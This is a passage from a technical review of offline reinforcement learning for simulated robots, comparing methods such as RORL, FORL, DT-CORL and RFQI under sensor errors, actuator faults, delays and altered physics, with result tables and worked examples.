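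RORL's extra training terms slow training. On Hopper's medium data, an epoch of 1,000 training steps took 29.6 seconds with RORL, 17.9 with EDAC and 12.7 with SAC-10. Over the full 3,000 epochs, RORL would take about 25 hours and EDAC about 15. CQL was slightly slower than RORL at 32.4 seconds an epoch, and PBRL took 103.

### Which part provides the robustness

Yang and colleagues removed RORL's additions one at a time on Walker2d's medium data. These are the average scores over the five attacks:

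- Full RORL: 71.2
- Without smoothing the Q-function: 68.7
- Without smoothing the policy: 65.3
- With the penalty on unfamiliar actions only at logged states: 52.4
- Without that penalty: 45.2

Removing the penalty therefore did far more damage than removing either form of smoothing. Applying it only at logged states recovered about 7 of the 26 lost points, and extending it to nearby states recovered the other 19. This is good evidence that pessimism can help against false observations if it covers nearby states as well as unfamiliar actions at logged states. CQL's failure in the first experiment fits this explanation, since its penalty applies only at logged states.

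Part of the loss probably came from a policy that was weaker even without attacks. Removing the penalty lowered the score under random noise from 94.1 to 68.4, and such noise usually does little harm to these ensembles. The attacks also did proportionally more damage without the penalty. Under the simple minimum-Q attack, full RORL kept 75% of its random-noise score, while the version without the penalty kept 52%.

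These figures come from a single dataset, and the penalty isn't always needed. Yang and colleagues turned it off for HalfCheetah because taking the minimum of ten networks already made the estimates pessimistic enough.

### What the attack tests leave out

Yang and colleagues trained separate RORL policies for the unperturbed benchmark, where the average score was 85.7, and for the attack tests. In training, they used nearby states at most 0.01 away for the benchmark and mostly between 0.01 and 0.07 away for the attack tests, to prepare the policies for larger errors. The two sets of results therefore do not show that a single policy can have both the highest nominal score and the greatest robustness. In a further test that attacked the benchmark policies at radii up to 0.05, RORL's scores fell more slowly than those of the other methods on most tasks.

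The strongest attacks also require access to the trained networks. The random attack is probably closer to an ordinary sensor fault, since a faulty encoder's errors are not chosen to do the most damage, and RORL had no consistent advantage under that attack. Deliberate attacks are still useful for finding weaknesses that random trials would rarely reveal.

Each minimum-Q attack used the Q-function of the policy under attack. If that function is jagged or inaccurate, it can misdirect the attack and make a fragile policy look robust. To check this, Yang and colleagues attacked EDAC with RORL's Q-functions. At the largest radius on Walker2d, RORL's lead grew from 37 points to 51, so the original comparison had understated its advantage.

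The experiments also bounded every error by a fixed fraction of each reading's spread in the data, whereas real sensors can fail completely or drift much further. The motors and the physics stayed the same. Ayabe and colleagues note that offline research has mostly studied errors in observations, although *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) found offline policies more vulnerable than online ones to errors in the executed action.

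### S4RL: slightly altered copies of the data

A year before RORL, *S4RL* (Sinha, Mandlekar and Garg, 2021) used a simpler form of smoothing. It made altered copies of each logged state and averaged the Q-values over them during training. This makes sense only when the changes are small, because each copy keeps the original state's reward.

They compared seven ways of altering the states. The best one shifted each state slightly in the direction that changed the value fastest. It raised CQL's average score on twelve D4RL datasets from 50.0 to 61.6, while simple random noise raised it to 60.6. Setting one randomly chosen reading to zero, as a dead sensor might, lowered the average to 45.3.

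The size of the change mattered a lot. On a simulated arm reaching for a target, the best method succeeded in 93% of trials with a step size of 0.0001, but in only 50% with a step size of 0.01. Plain CQL succeeded in 77%.

Sinha and colleagues tested all these policies with accurate observations, so their results show that altered copies can help a policy learn from limited data, but not that the policy can then cope with faulty sensors. When Yang and colleagues added S4RL to PBRL and attacked the resulting policies, they found only slightly more robustness on Walker2d and almost no change on HalfCheetah. RORL's additional penalty on nearby unfamiliar states may explain why it did better.

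### Attacks on TD3+BC, CQL and BCQ

RORL's main attack tests compared only ensemble methods. In *Towards Robust Policy*, Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024) attacked CQL and two methods that keep the policy near the logged actions, TD3+BC and BCQ. They trained each method on Walker2d's expert, medium-expert and medium-replay data and allowed observation errors of up to 0.05.

Their actor attack and critic attack correspond to Yang and colleagues' action-difference and minimum-Q attacks. They also devised a stronger critic attack for cases where the victim's Q-function is unreliable. The attacker first watches the policy for up to 10,000 steps in the test environment and trains a new Q-function on what it does. These are the normalised scores:

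| Algorithm | No attack | Random noise | Actor attack | Attack using its own Q-function | Attack using a new Q-function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 73.5 | 73.0 | 70.1 | 43.7 | 48.2 |
| CQL | 55.8 | 54.9 | 42.9 | 36.7 | 13.8 |
| BCQ | 49.8 | 48.7 | 41.8 | 17.2 | 16.1 |

CQL kept 66% of its nominal score when the attacker used CQL's own Q-function, but only 25% when the attacker trained a new one. The first attack therefore made CQL look much more robust than it was. This matches what Yang and colleagues found when they swapped Q-functions.

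The type of pessimism does not explain the ranking. Under the attack with a new Q-function, TD3+BC kept 66% of its score and BCQ kept 32%, although both algorithms keep the policy close to the data. Either result would be hard to predict from the algorithm's conservatism.

Random noise also did more harm in some cases than it did on average. It reduced TD3+BC's score on HalfCheetah from 102.7 to 62.4 with expert training data, but only from 43.2 to 42.6 with medium-replay data. The expert data contains a faster gait and a narrower range of states, and either could make the policy more sensitive to errors.

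Nguyen and colleagues then added two defences to TD3+BC. Both generate false states during training. The actor defence penalises the squared change in the policy's action:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\pi(\tilde{s}) - \pi(s))^2\right]$$

where $\tilde{s}$ is the false state. The critic defence does the same for the Q-value of a logged action. Unlike RORL, neither adds a separate penalty for unfamiliar actions at the false states.

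The defences helped only slightly. The policy scored 0.87 without attacks, and its average score under attack rose from 0.53 to 0.57 with the actor defence and to 0.55 with the critic defence. The paper reports these as gains of 11% and 10%, but its rounded scores imply about 8% and 4%. Training time rose from 3.1 hours to 4.6 hours with the actor defence and 5.6 hours with the critic defence.

The actor defence's effect also varied widely between datasets, which the average does not show. It raised the score under the critic attack from 36.3 to 48.9 on medium-expert data but lowered it from 21.0 to 18.9 on medium-replay data. It could also reduce performance without attacks, as on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, where the score fell from 91.9 to 66.9. These results give further reason to doubt that smoothing alone is enough, although a direct comparison with RORL would need the same base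 algorithm and attacks.

### Correcting the observation before acting

Another approach leaves the policy unchanged and tries to recover the true state before the policy acts. In *DMBP*, Yang and Xu (2024) did this with a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to remove noise step by step. They suggested that RORL's performance might decline quickly as errors grew, particularly on robots with many sensors and joints.

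DMBP's network receives the noisy reading, the previous action and its own estimates of earlier states. It removes the noise 50 times in parallel and gives the policy the average of the results. Each estimate helps produce the next, so small mistakes could build up. To prevent this, Yang and Xu trained the network on runs of several steps in which it had to use its own earlier estimates.

They report that adding DMBP to existing offline algorithms made them much more robust to random noise and attacks. DMBP can also fill in missing readings, a fault that RORL's bounded errors do not represent. They added noise to the raw readings instead of the rescaled ones, so the same $\epsilon$ does not mean the same error in the two papers.

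A newer test uses errors that stay the same throughout an episode, such as those of a badly calibrated sensor. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) trained policies on accurate data, then tested them with an offset added to their observations. The offset changed only between episodes, following patterns in real-world time series. In a maze, the ball might appear several squares north of its true position for the whole episode.

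RORL did no better in this test than TD3+BC, an ordinary algorithm. In the large maze from D4RL, RORL had an average normalised score of 2.8, compared with 3.0 for TD3+BC. Both policies were steering through the wrong part of the maze, and RORL's smooth response to a false position does not recover the true one.

Ada and colleagues' method, FORL, looks for clues in the ball's movement. If the observation is $o_t = s_t + b$, where $b$ is the constant offset, then

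$$o_t - o_{t-1} = s_t - s_{t-1}$$

The offset cancels out, so the observed movement is correct even when the position is wrong. If the ball moves north for three steps and then hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of a wall. A diffusion model trained on the original data uses such histories to propose possible positions.

Several places in the maze may fit the same history, so FORL also uses the offsets of earlier episodes to forecast the current one. For each coordinate, it then picks the forecast position closest to any position the diffusion model proposes. Suppose the diffusion model proposes 2 or 7 on one axis, and the forecasts put the ball at 4.1, 5.0 or 6.6. FORL picks 6.6 because it is 0.4 from the proposed 7, closer than the other forecasts are to either proposal.

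This requires knowledge of past offsets, which might come from regular recalibration. No true offsets, including the current one, become available during the test period. When Ada and colleagues also withheld the past offsets, the diffusion model alone still did much better than an uncorrected policy, but the full method's average score was almost twice as high.

In the large maze, they tested several corrections with the same RORL policy:

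| Correction added to RORL | Average normalised score |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8 |
| Forecast of the offset | 21.6 |
| Forecast combined with DMBP | 18.4 |
| FORL | 71.9 |

With TD3+BC, FORL reached only 34.4. RORL's training therefore made a large difference once FORL had removed most of the error, although it made no difference on its own. The remaining errors may be small enough for RORL's smoothing and pessimism about nearby states to help.

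## Actuator faults: conservative policies against online ones

RORL smooths a policy's response to false sensor readings, which does not help when a motor weakens, because the readings are then correct and only the executed torque is wrong.

In *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, first released in December 2024, Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues tested how offline policies cope with actuator faults. They trained BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL on D4RL data for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, a four-legged robot. For comparison, they trained SAC, TD3 and PPO online in the simulator. PPO improves its policy in small steps from its latest experience.

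Each fault multiplied the torque at every joint by a factor that stayed fixed throughout the episode. Torques could be up to 30% too weak or too strong on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and up to 50% on Ant. One test drew new random faults for each of 1,000 episodes. Another used the most damaging fault a search found for the policy under test.

### Searching for the worst fault

The search used differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate faults by trial and error:

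1. Generate random faults (45 for Hopper, 90 for HalfCheetah and 120 for Ant) and measure the policy's average return under each.
2. Take the most damaging fault so far and add a scaled difference between two other faults.
3. Mix the result with an existing fault, so that some joints keep their old values, and cut any value outside the limits.
4. Replace the existing fault if the new one lowers the return at least as much.
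5. Repeat for 30 generations.

Suppose the worst fault so far changes Hopper's three torques by −20%, +10% and −25%, and two other faults differ by −10, +5 and +10 percentage points. With a scaling factor of 0.8, step 2 gives changes of −28%, +14% and −17%.

The search uses only the robot's returns, so it avoids the errors that an inaccurate Q-function caused in some of the attacks on observations. It may still miss the most damaging fault, so the true worst-case return may be lower than the reported one.

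### Returns under faults

The table gives the average return of the three algorithms in each group. Retention is for the worst fault.

| Robot | Training | No fault | Random faults | Worst fault | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Offline, expert data | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 | 6% |
| HalfCheetah | Offline, medium-expert data | 9,756 | 7,439 | 1,817 | 19% |
| HalfCheetah | Offline, medium data | 5,536 | 5,103 | 3,281 | 59% |
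| HalfCheetah | Online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 | 58% |
| Ant | Offline, expert data | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 | Below zero |
| Ant | Offline, medium-expert data | 4,323 | 3,483 | 1,459 | 34% |
| Ant | Offline, medium data | 3,980 | 3,247 | 1,711 | 43% |
| Ant | Online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 | 25% |
| Hopper | Offline, expert data | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 | 15% |
| Hopper | Offline, medium-expert data | 2,289 | 1,359 | 462 | 20% |
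| Hopper | Offline, medium data | 1,733 | 1,389 | 649 | 37% |
| Hopper | Online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 | 14% |

For Hopper's medium-expert policies, the paper reports averages of 1,262 under random faults and 700 under the worst fault. The table uses 1,359 and 462, the averages calculated from the paper's figures for the three separate algorithms. Under the worst fault, this correction moves medium-expert data from first among the three datasets to second, between expert and medium data.

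The offline policies trained on expert data did far worse than the online ones on HalfCheetah and Ant, but on Hopper both groups lost about 85% of their return. The gap was much smaller under random faults, where the offline policies kept between 64% and 72% of their nominal return and the online policies between 67% and 83%. On HalfCheetah, the offline policies still had the higher return under these faults.

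The result for Ant depends heavily on the size of the fault. When the limit was 30% instead of 50%, the same offline policies averaged a return of 1,689 under the worst fault, or 38% of their nominal return. The paper gives no online results at that setting.

### Offline training or narrow data

Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues conclude that the fragility comes mainly from "the offline setting itself". They point out that all three offline algorithms did badly under the worst faults, whether their policies were deterministic or random. They attribute this to the lack of feedback from new trials.

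Their results with other datasets suggest that this is not the full explanation. When trained offline on medium data, the same three algorithms kept as much of their return as the online policies on HalfCheetah. On Ant and Hopper, they kept more of it and also had higher returns under the worst fault. Pessimistic training on a fixed dataset therefore does not always produce a policy more fragile than an online one.

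Narrow data is a plausible alternative explanation, and the paper proposes that data coverage matters. Expert logs mostly repeat one polished gait, so they contain few examples of recovery when a weak motor leaves the robot in an unusual posture. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (2022) had earlier observed that robustness to altered physics can depend on the available data.

However, medium data also produces slower gaits, and a slower robot may be harder to knock over. The medium-expert data helps separate the two explanations because it also contains expert behaviour. On HalfCheetah, TD3+BC had almost the same nominal return with expert and medium-expert data (11,713 and 11,729), but its return under the worst fault rose from 1,227 to 2,273. On Ant, the average for the three algorithms rose from −1,280 to 1,459 with little change in nominal return. Speed cannot explain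 these gains, but the medium-expert dataset is also twice as large, which may have contributed.

To measure coverage, Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues grouped similar state-action pairs from the expert and medium data into 100 clusters. On HalfCheetah and Ant, the medium data was spread more evenly across the clusters. On Hopper, the two datasets had almost the same spread, yet medium data raised the return under the worst fault from 376 to 649. Something else, such as the slower gait, may have helped there, or the clusters may have been too coarse to show a useful difference.

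The online average also combines very different results. On HalfCheetah, PPO kept 88% of its nominal return under the worst fault, TD3 52% and SAC 37%. The fairest comparison is between TD3 and its offline version, TD3+BC, which kept 10% with expert data and 62% with medium data. For this pair, the choice of dataset made a larger difference than whether training was online or offline.

### Adding perturbed actions to the data

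Training with faults often makes online learners more robust. Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues tried to imitate this offline by applying faults to every action in the expert datasets and retraining the policies. They used random faults for one set and worst-case faults for another, with a limit of 30% on all three robots.

Random changes had little consistent effect. Average returns under the worst fault rose from 376 to 444 on Hopper and from 1,689 to 2,036 on Ant, but fell from 595 to 437 on HalfCheetah. Worst-case changes sharply reduced returns even when the motors worked properly, from 10,814 to 857 on HalfCheetah and from 2,533 to 454 on Hopper.

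The paper attributes the failure to a log that lacks the outcomes of the changed actions, because it keeps the original rewards and next states. If the original log contains a torque of 10 newton-metres and the posture that followed, the altered log pairs that posture with a torque of 8. A policy trained on the altered log learns to command 8 where the robot needs 10, and a weak motor then reduces the torque to 6.4.

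Correcting the data for a known fault of this kind would mean changing the action in the opposite direction. Pairing the original outcome with 12.5, the command that the weak motor needs, would describe the faulty robot correctly, provided the motor accepts that command. The experiment therefore shows that changing actions without their outcomes doesn't work, but data recorded on faulty robots or relabelled in this way might still work.

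### Can a policy close to its data compensate?

In their 2025 paper, Ayabe and colleagues argue that conservative training and robustness to actuator faults are incompatible. They consider methods that limit the difference between the learned policy $\pi$ and the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$:

$$D\left(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\pi_\beta(\cdot \mid s)\right) \leq \epsilon$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between the two policies' action distributions in state $s$. Their lemma covers faults that require commands outside this limit in some states, as with the weak knee motor under a strict constraint. They argue that the clean data does not show what happens under the fault, and that the limit keeps the policy from changing enough.

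The exception is data that already covers the necessary commands, but Ayabe and colleagues consider such coverage unlikely for worst-case faults. Compensating for such a fault often requires commands that work badly on a healthy robot, so the logs probably contain few of them, and pessimism makes a policy less likely to use rare actions.

The lemma follows almost directly from its assumption, since a policy cannot choose a command that its training forbids. It does not establish how often real faults require such commands. It describes TD3+BC only approximately, because TD3+BC penalises distance from the data without setting a firm limit.

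The lack of data about the fault would be a problem even without pessimism. In the weak-motor example, a command of 12.5 is right for the faulty robot but too strong for a healthy one. For a learner with only healthy-robot data, 10 is the better choice, even if the logs contain both commands. Broad data probably helps in another way, by teaching the policy to recover. If a weak knee leaves the robot in a deeper crouch, a policy that has learned from crouches may push harder from there. An adaptive policy could also infer the fault from the robot's earlier movements.

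### Practising with faults after offline training

Ayabe and colleagues' remedy is to train a policy offline and then continue training it in a simulator with faulty motors. They started with TD3+BC policies trained on expert data and trained them for another one million steps with ordinary TD3, which lacks the term that keeps actions close to those in the dataset. They used differential evolution to find the faults for this further training, then ran a new search to find different faults for the test.

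These are the normalised scores under the worst faults, averaged over five training runs:

| Robot | Offline only | Practice without faults | Practice with random faults | Practice with worst-case faults | Online from scratch with worst-case faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 13.7 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 83.5 | 57.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 12.1 | 41.0 | 51.7 | 55.3 | 27.6 |
| Ant | −21.0 | 32.9 | 56.2 | 91.6 | 24.0 |

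Practice with worst-case faults gave the best result on every robot. The policies trained from scratch are a weak comparison for HalfCheetah and Ant, where they scored only about 34 even without faults. Their results are evidence that offline training saved a lot of practice, but not of how well online training could do with more time.

Practice without faults also helped on HalfCheetah and Ant, but barely on Hopper. The gains fit the idea that wider experience can make a policy more robust. However, the researchers removed the constraint and added new experience at the same time, so this comparison cannot show which change mattered.

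A separate experiment tested the constraint by keeping the TD3+BC penalty during practice with worst-case faults. The policies improved more slowly and finished slightly lower. Staying close to stored actions was therefore a fairly small disadvantage once a policy could practise with faults, and the lack of experience with faults seems to have been the larger problem. The penalty was also milder than in offline training because most or all of the stored actions came from the practice itself. On Hopper, the replay buffer, which holds the experience used for training, contained no offline data at the start, so the penalty kept the policy close to its own recent behaviour instead of the expert's.

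The Hopper policy became more robust to faults, but its score without them fell from 111.1 to 84.3. Ayabe and colleagues therefore tried making faults more frequent when the policy improved and less frequent when it got worse. After three million steps, Hopper scored 97.5 without faults and 81.5 under the worst ones, and Ant scored 130.8 and 118.5. Progress was uneven, and Hopper's score without faults dropped to 75.0 partway through.

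The same approach worked with IQL, which handles unfamiliar actions differently. Before further training with SAC, IQL's policies scored 15.8 on Hopper, 4.9 on HalfCheetah and −24.0 on Ant under the worst faults. After three million steps with SAC, they scored 66.9, 65.9 and 113.9. IQL's starting policy for Hopper scored 107.6 without faults, about twice the score in the group's earlier study, so the earlier Hopper average understates what offline training can achieve.

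The gains did not always carry over to a different pattern of faults. In another test, the attacker used the original policy's Q-function to choose a new torque error at every step. On Ant, the original offline policy scored 72.1 under this attack, while the policy trained with constant faults scored 49.6. Training with errors that changed at every step raised the score to 97.1. The offline policy had scored −21.0 under a constant fault, so its robustness depended strongly on whether the error lasted for a whole episode or changed at every step.

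### Tests that vary the strength of pessimism

Testing the constraint directly would mean training one algorithm on one dataset at several strengths of pessimism, then running each policy on robots with weak motors or altered physics. The closest published experiments each do only part of this. RORL's ablation, for example, removed a pessimistic penalty but tested the policies with false observations.

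Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer varied pessimism over a wide range in *Generalization in offline RL*. A simulated two-jointed arm had to reach a target. The training data covered four shoulder positions spaced 90 degrees apart on a circle, and the test used positions all around the circle. To control the amount of pessimism exactly, they trained a network to copy values that they had lowered. Equivalent positions had the same values in one version but not in the other.

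| Largest reduction in value | Test return, matching values | Test return, mismatched values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

Strong pessimism did a lot of harm, but only when it treated equivalent positions differently. The paper also proves that a very pessimistic value function with the right symmetry can generalise better than a mildly pessimistic one without it. In offline training, uneven data could lead the value function to penalise a good action in one position but not in its mirror image, which would produce the harmful form of pessimism.

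This is good evidence against a simple rule that more pessimism makes a policy less adaptable. It has limited relevance to weak motors because rotating the arm does not change what a torque does. A fault in a single joint may also break the symmetry the method relies on.

*Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the weight of a pessimistic penalty in a method that learns from several tasks. In tasks that require a simulated cheetah to run at different speeds, a weight of 5.0 noticeably reduced test performance compared with weights of 0.5 and 1.0. The weight made little difference on a simpler navigation task. These tasks change the goal but not the robot's physics.

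*Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Structured f-Divergence Regularization* (2024) changes the dynamics in a small artificial problem with a fixed dataset. It compares PEVI, which is pessimistic about poorly covered actions, with R2PVI, which is also designed to handle altered dynamics. PEVI did better than R2PVI after small changes and worse after large ones. The researchers varied how strongly R2PVI guards against altered dynamics, so the experiment does not show how PEVI's degree of pessimism affects its performance.

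Two studies examine policies that keep learning after offline training. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) finds that the value of old data depends on how well it covers the problem relative to how much the environment has changed. In its simulations, better coverage could help more than a pessimistic method of using the data. *ANCHOR* (2026) compares CQL with and without its pessimistic penalty during later online training and finds that keeping the penalty can limit final performance. This agrees with the handicap Ayabe and colleagues found, although the environment in *ANCHOR* stayed the same.

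Chen and colleagues suggest that limited data and conservative updates may explain why robust offline methods improve less on their base algorithms than robust online methods do. Neither explanation is established, but the actuator experiments support limited data more strongly, because changing the dataset while keeping the algorithms the same made a large difference.

### Delayed signals

A motor can also deliver the right torque too late. In *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Zhan, Wu and colleagues trained policies for robots with delays using only data without delays. They modelled the delays as late observations, which also covers late actions.

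If an observation is 16 steps old, the policy can still infer the current state from it and the 16 actions taken since. One approach is to give the policy the old observation and all of those actions as input. For Hopper, which has 11 sensor readings and three torques, this increases the input from 11 numbers to 11 + 16 × 3 = 59, and the policy needs much more data.

Zhan and colleagues' method, DT-CORL, instead trains a transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences, to predict the current state. Ordinary logs are enough for this. The network receives a state from 16 steps earlier and the actions that followed, and the log contains the correct answer. The policy then acts on the predicted state $\hat{s}$, and its training maximises

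$$Q(\hat{s},\pi(\hat{s})) - \alpha\lVert a-\pi(\hat{s})\rVert^2$$

where $a$ is the logged action and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the constraint. As in TD3+BC, the second term keeps the policy close to its data.

These are the normalised scores with expert data and a constant delay:

| Robot | Method | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | CQL | 7.9 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Hopper | CQL with predicted states | 81.1 | 43.3 | 45.9 |
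| Hopper | DT-CORL | 112.9 | 113.1 | 112.2 |
| Walker2d | CQL with predicted states | 111.1 | 110.8 | 97.7 |
| Walker2d | DT-CORL | 110.9 | 111.2 | 110.5 |
| HalfCheetah | CQL with predicted states | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| HalfCheetah | DT-CORL | 20.6 | 5.1 | 5.2 |

On Hopper and Walker2d, DT-CORL remained at expert level even though it learned from narrow data and stayed close to it. This does not contradict Ayabe and colleagues' lemma, because a robot with a weak motor needs a different command from the expert's, while a delayed robot can still use the expert's action for its current posture if it can predict that posture.

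With a 16-step delay, training the predictor together with the policy instead of separately also raised the average score across four Hopper datasets from 68.3 to 98.5.

HalfCheetah remained difficult, probably in part because its control steps are longer. In the standard simulator settings, a 16-step delay lasts about 0.8 seconds on HalfCheetah but only 0.13 seconds on Hopper. More data helped somewhat. With an eight-step delay, DT-CORL scored 9.8 with a quarter of the medium dataset and 27.8 with all of it.

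DT-CORL needs to know the length of the delay, or at least its maximum. It coped with delays that varied randomly up to a known limit, but Zhan and colleagues leave unknown and changing delays to future work. They kept the constraint in every version of DT-CORL, so their results show that pessimism is compatible with robustness to delay, but not whether it contributes to that robustness.

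## Changed physics: robust fitted Q-iteration and worst-case models

DT-CORL prepares a policy for a delay of known length. Changes in physics are harder to specify in advance, because nobody knows exactly how slippery a floor will be or how stiff a joint will become. Robust reinforcement learning therefore defines a range of possible dynamics and trains a policy for the worst of them.

### Planning for the worst dynamics

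An ordinary Markov decision process has one set of dynamics. A robust Markov decision process, a framework that dates from work by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui in 2005, replaces it with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, a collection of dynamics that the policy might meet. The goal is the policy with the highest return under the worst member of the set:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi, P)$$

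where $J(\pi,P)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $P$. The set usually contains everything within a fixed distance, or radius, of the nominal dynamics $P^o$. For each state and action,

$$\mathcal{U}(s,a) = \{P : D(P, P^o(\cdot \mid s,a)) \leq \rho\}$$

A common choice for $D$ is total variation, the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A radius of 0 gives back the ordinary problem, and a radius of 1 allows any outcome at all. The Bellman update then uses the worst distribution in the set:

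$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Suppose a hopping robot takes a long stride. On the nominal floor, it lands upright with probability 0.9, in a state with value 10, and falls with probability 0.1, in a state with value 0. Ignoring the immediate reward and the discount, the stride has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. With a total-variation radius of 0.2, the worst-case model shifts 0.2 of the probability from landing to falling, which lowers the expected value to 0.7 × 10 = 7.

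### Limited data and changed physics

An offline learner has to estimate the 0.9 probability from its logs. If that estimate could be off by 0.1, a cautious learner adds 0.1 to the probability of a fall, which lowers the stride's value to 6.

The deduction for estimation error shrinks as the dataset grows, because that error typically halves with four times as much data. The deduction for changed physics uses a radius that the designer sets, and more data doesn't change that radius.

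| Amount of data | Allowance for estimation error | Value with this allowance alone | Value with a further 0.2 for changed physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 times as much | 0.05 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| 100 times as much | 0.01 | 8.9 | 6.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 9 | 7 |

The pessimism in CQL, MOPO and the ensemble methods corresponds to the third column. It can also protect against changed physics by accident, because an allowance of 0.1 covers a physical change of that size if the estimate happens to be accurate. This fits the earlier result that PEVI beat a robust method only when the dynamics changed slightly. However, this accidental protection shrinks as the logs grow.

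### How RFQI avoids a search over dynamics

Robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI) applies the worst-case update to a fixed dataset. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, the 2022 paper that introduced it, starts from a practical difficulty: the logs contain next states from the nominal dynamics only, so an algorithm cannot average over the other members of the set. The paper replaces the search over dynamics with a search over a single number, $\eta$. Rearranged slightly, its formula is

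$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')] = \max_{\eta \geq 0}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{P^o}[\min(V(s'),\eta)] - \rho\eta\right\}$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the best action in the next state. The right-hand side caps every next-state value at $\eta$, averages the capped values under the nominal dynamics, and subtracts $\rho\eta$. For the long stride, with a radius of 0.2:

- $\eta = 5$ gives 4.5 − 1 = 3.5
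- $\eta = 10$ gives 9 − 2 = 7
- $\eta = 12$ gives 9 − 2.4 = 6.6

The maximum is 7, the same answer we get by moving the probability by hand. This form of the equation assumes a "fail state", such as lying on the floor, which earns no reward and which the robot can never leave. Without one, the algorithm would have to find the lowest value over all states, which is impractical when a neural network stores the values.

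Searching for $\eta$ separately at every state and action would take too long, so RFQI trains an extra network $g(s,a)$ to output it. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Estimate the value $V(s')$ of the next state in each logged transition.
2. Train $g$ to minimise the average of $\max(g(s,a) - V(s'), 0) - (1-\rho)g(s,a)$.
3. Give each transition the target $r + \gamma\left[(1-\rho)g(s,a) - \max(g(s,a) - V(s'), 0)\right]$.
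4. Fit the Q-networks to these targets by least squares.

With $g = 10$ and a radius of 0.2, a logged upright landing contributes 8 to the target and a logged fall contributes −2, so RFQI in effect counts each logged fall as worse than it was. Landings make up nine-tenths of the data, so the average is again 7.

The guarantee for RFQI requires logs that cover every state and action that any policy would visit often in the nominal environment. An expert's Hopper log does not, because a policy that throws the robot backwards reaches states the expert never visited. The guarantee also requires networks that can closely approximate the updated values and the best $\eta$.

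If all this holds, the gap between the learned policy and the best robust policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ logged transitions, apart from the networks' approximation errors. The bound on the data needed grows as $1/\rho^2$, so halving the radius $\rho$ quadruples the bound. This growth at small radii probably comes from the method of proof, since a radius of zero is just ordinary offline learning.

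### RFQI on altered robots

The experiments compared RFQI with FQI, the same procedure without the worst-case update. Both used BCQ's generative model to propose actions that resemble the logged ones, so the comparison isolates the effect of the worst-case update. In practice, the generative model makes RFQI cautious about actions the data doesn't cover as well as about changed physics, but RFQI's theory doesn't include this caution about data.

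The paper altered one physical property at a time and measured the average return over 20 episodes. These are approximate returns at some of the larger changes:

| Robot and data | Change | FQI | RFQI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mixed data | Foot-joint stiffness raised from 0 to 15 | 1,400 | 3,200 |
| Hopper, D4RL medium | Joint damping changed by 30% | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| HalfCheetah, D4RL medium | Joint stiffness changed by more than 50% | 4,300 | 5,500 |

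On Hopper, RFQI kept almost all of its nominal return when the damping was altered. On CartPole, a simpler task in which a cart balances a pole, RFQI's return was 75% higher than FQI's when each action had a 40% chance of being disturbed. It did about as well there as an online method trained on several versions of the physics.

RFQI's advantage did not extend to every change. With D4RL data, RFQI and FQI performed similarly under changes to Hopper's motor range or thigh stiffness, or to HalfCheetah's damping or joint friction. With the mixed Hopper data, however, RFQI performed better than FQI when the motor range changed. The mixed data came from a SAC policy trained with its motors limited to 85% of their range, which took random actions 30% of the time during data collection. As in the tests with faulty motors, both the data and the algorithm seem to have mattered.

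The researchers chose the radius by grid search over values from 0.2 to 0.6. The best was 0.5 for CartPole and Hopper and 0.3 for HalfCheetah. An operator who cannot run the altered robot cannot choose the radius this way. A radius of 0.5 is very cautious, since it would cut the value of the long stride from 9 to 4.

Even that radius does not contain the altered robots. The MuJoCo simulators are deterministic, so a little extra damping moves the next state from one exact point to another nearby. The total-variation distance between two different points is 1, the maximum, however close they are. RFQI's guarantee therefore does not apply to its own MuJoCo tests, and its good results there must come from a more general tendency to avoid actions that can end badly. Wasserstein distance avoids this problem because it depends on how far the outcome moves, and the later DROCO method recasts Wasserstein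 sets as small perturbations of the state.

A newer test was much less favourable to RFQI. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* added small random noise to the robots' movements and ran nine algorithms on twelve D4RL datasets. RFQI had the lowest average score, 30.9, compared with 60.7 for CQL. The paper gives no noise-free scores for RFQI, so its policies may have been weak even without the noise.

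### Guarantees that need less data

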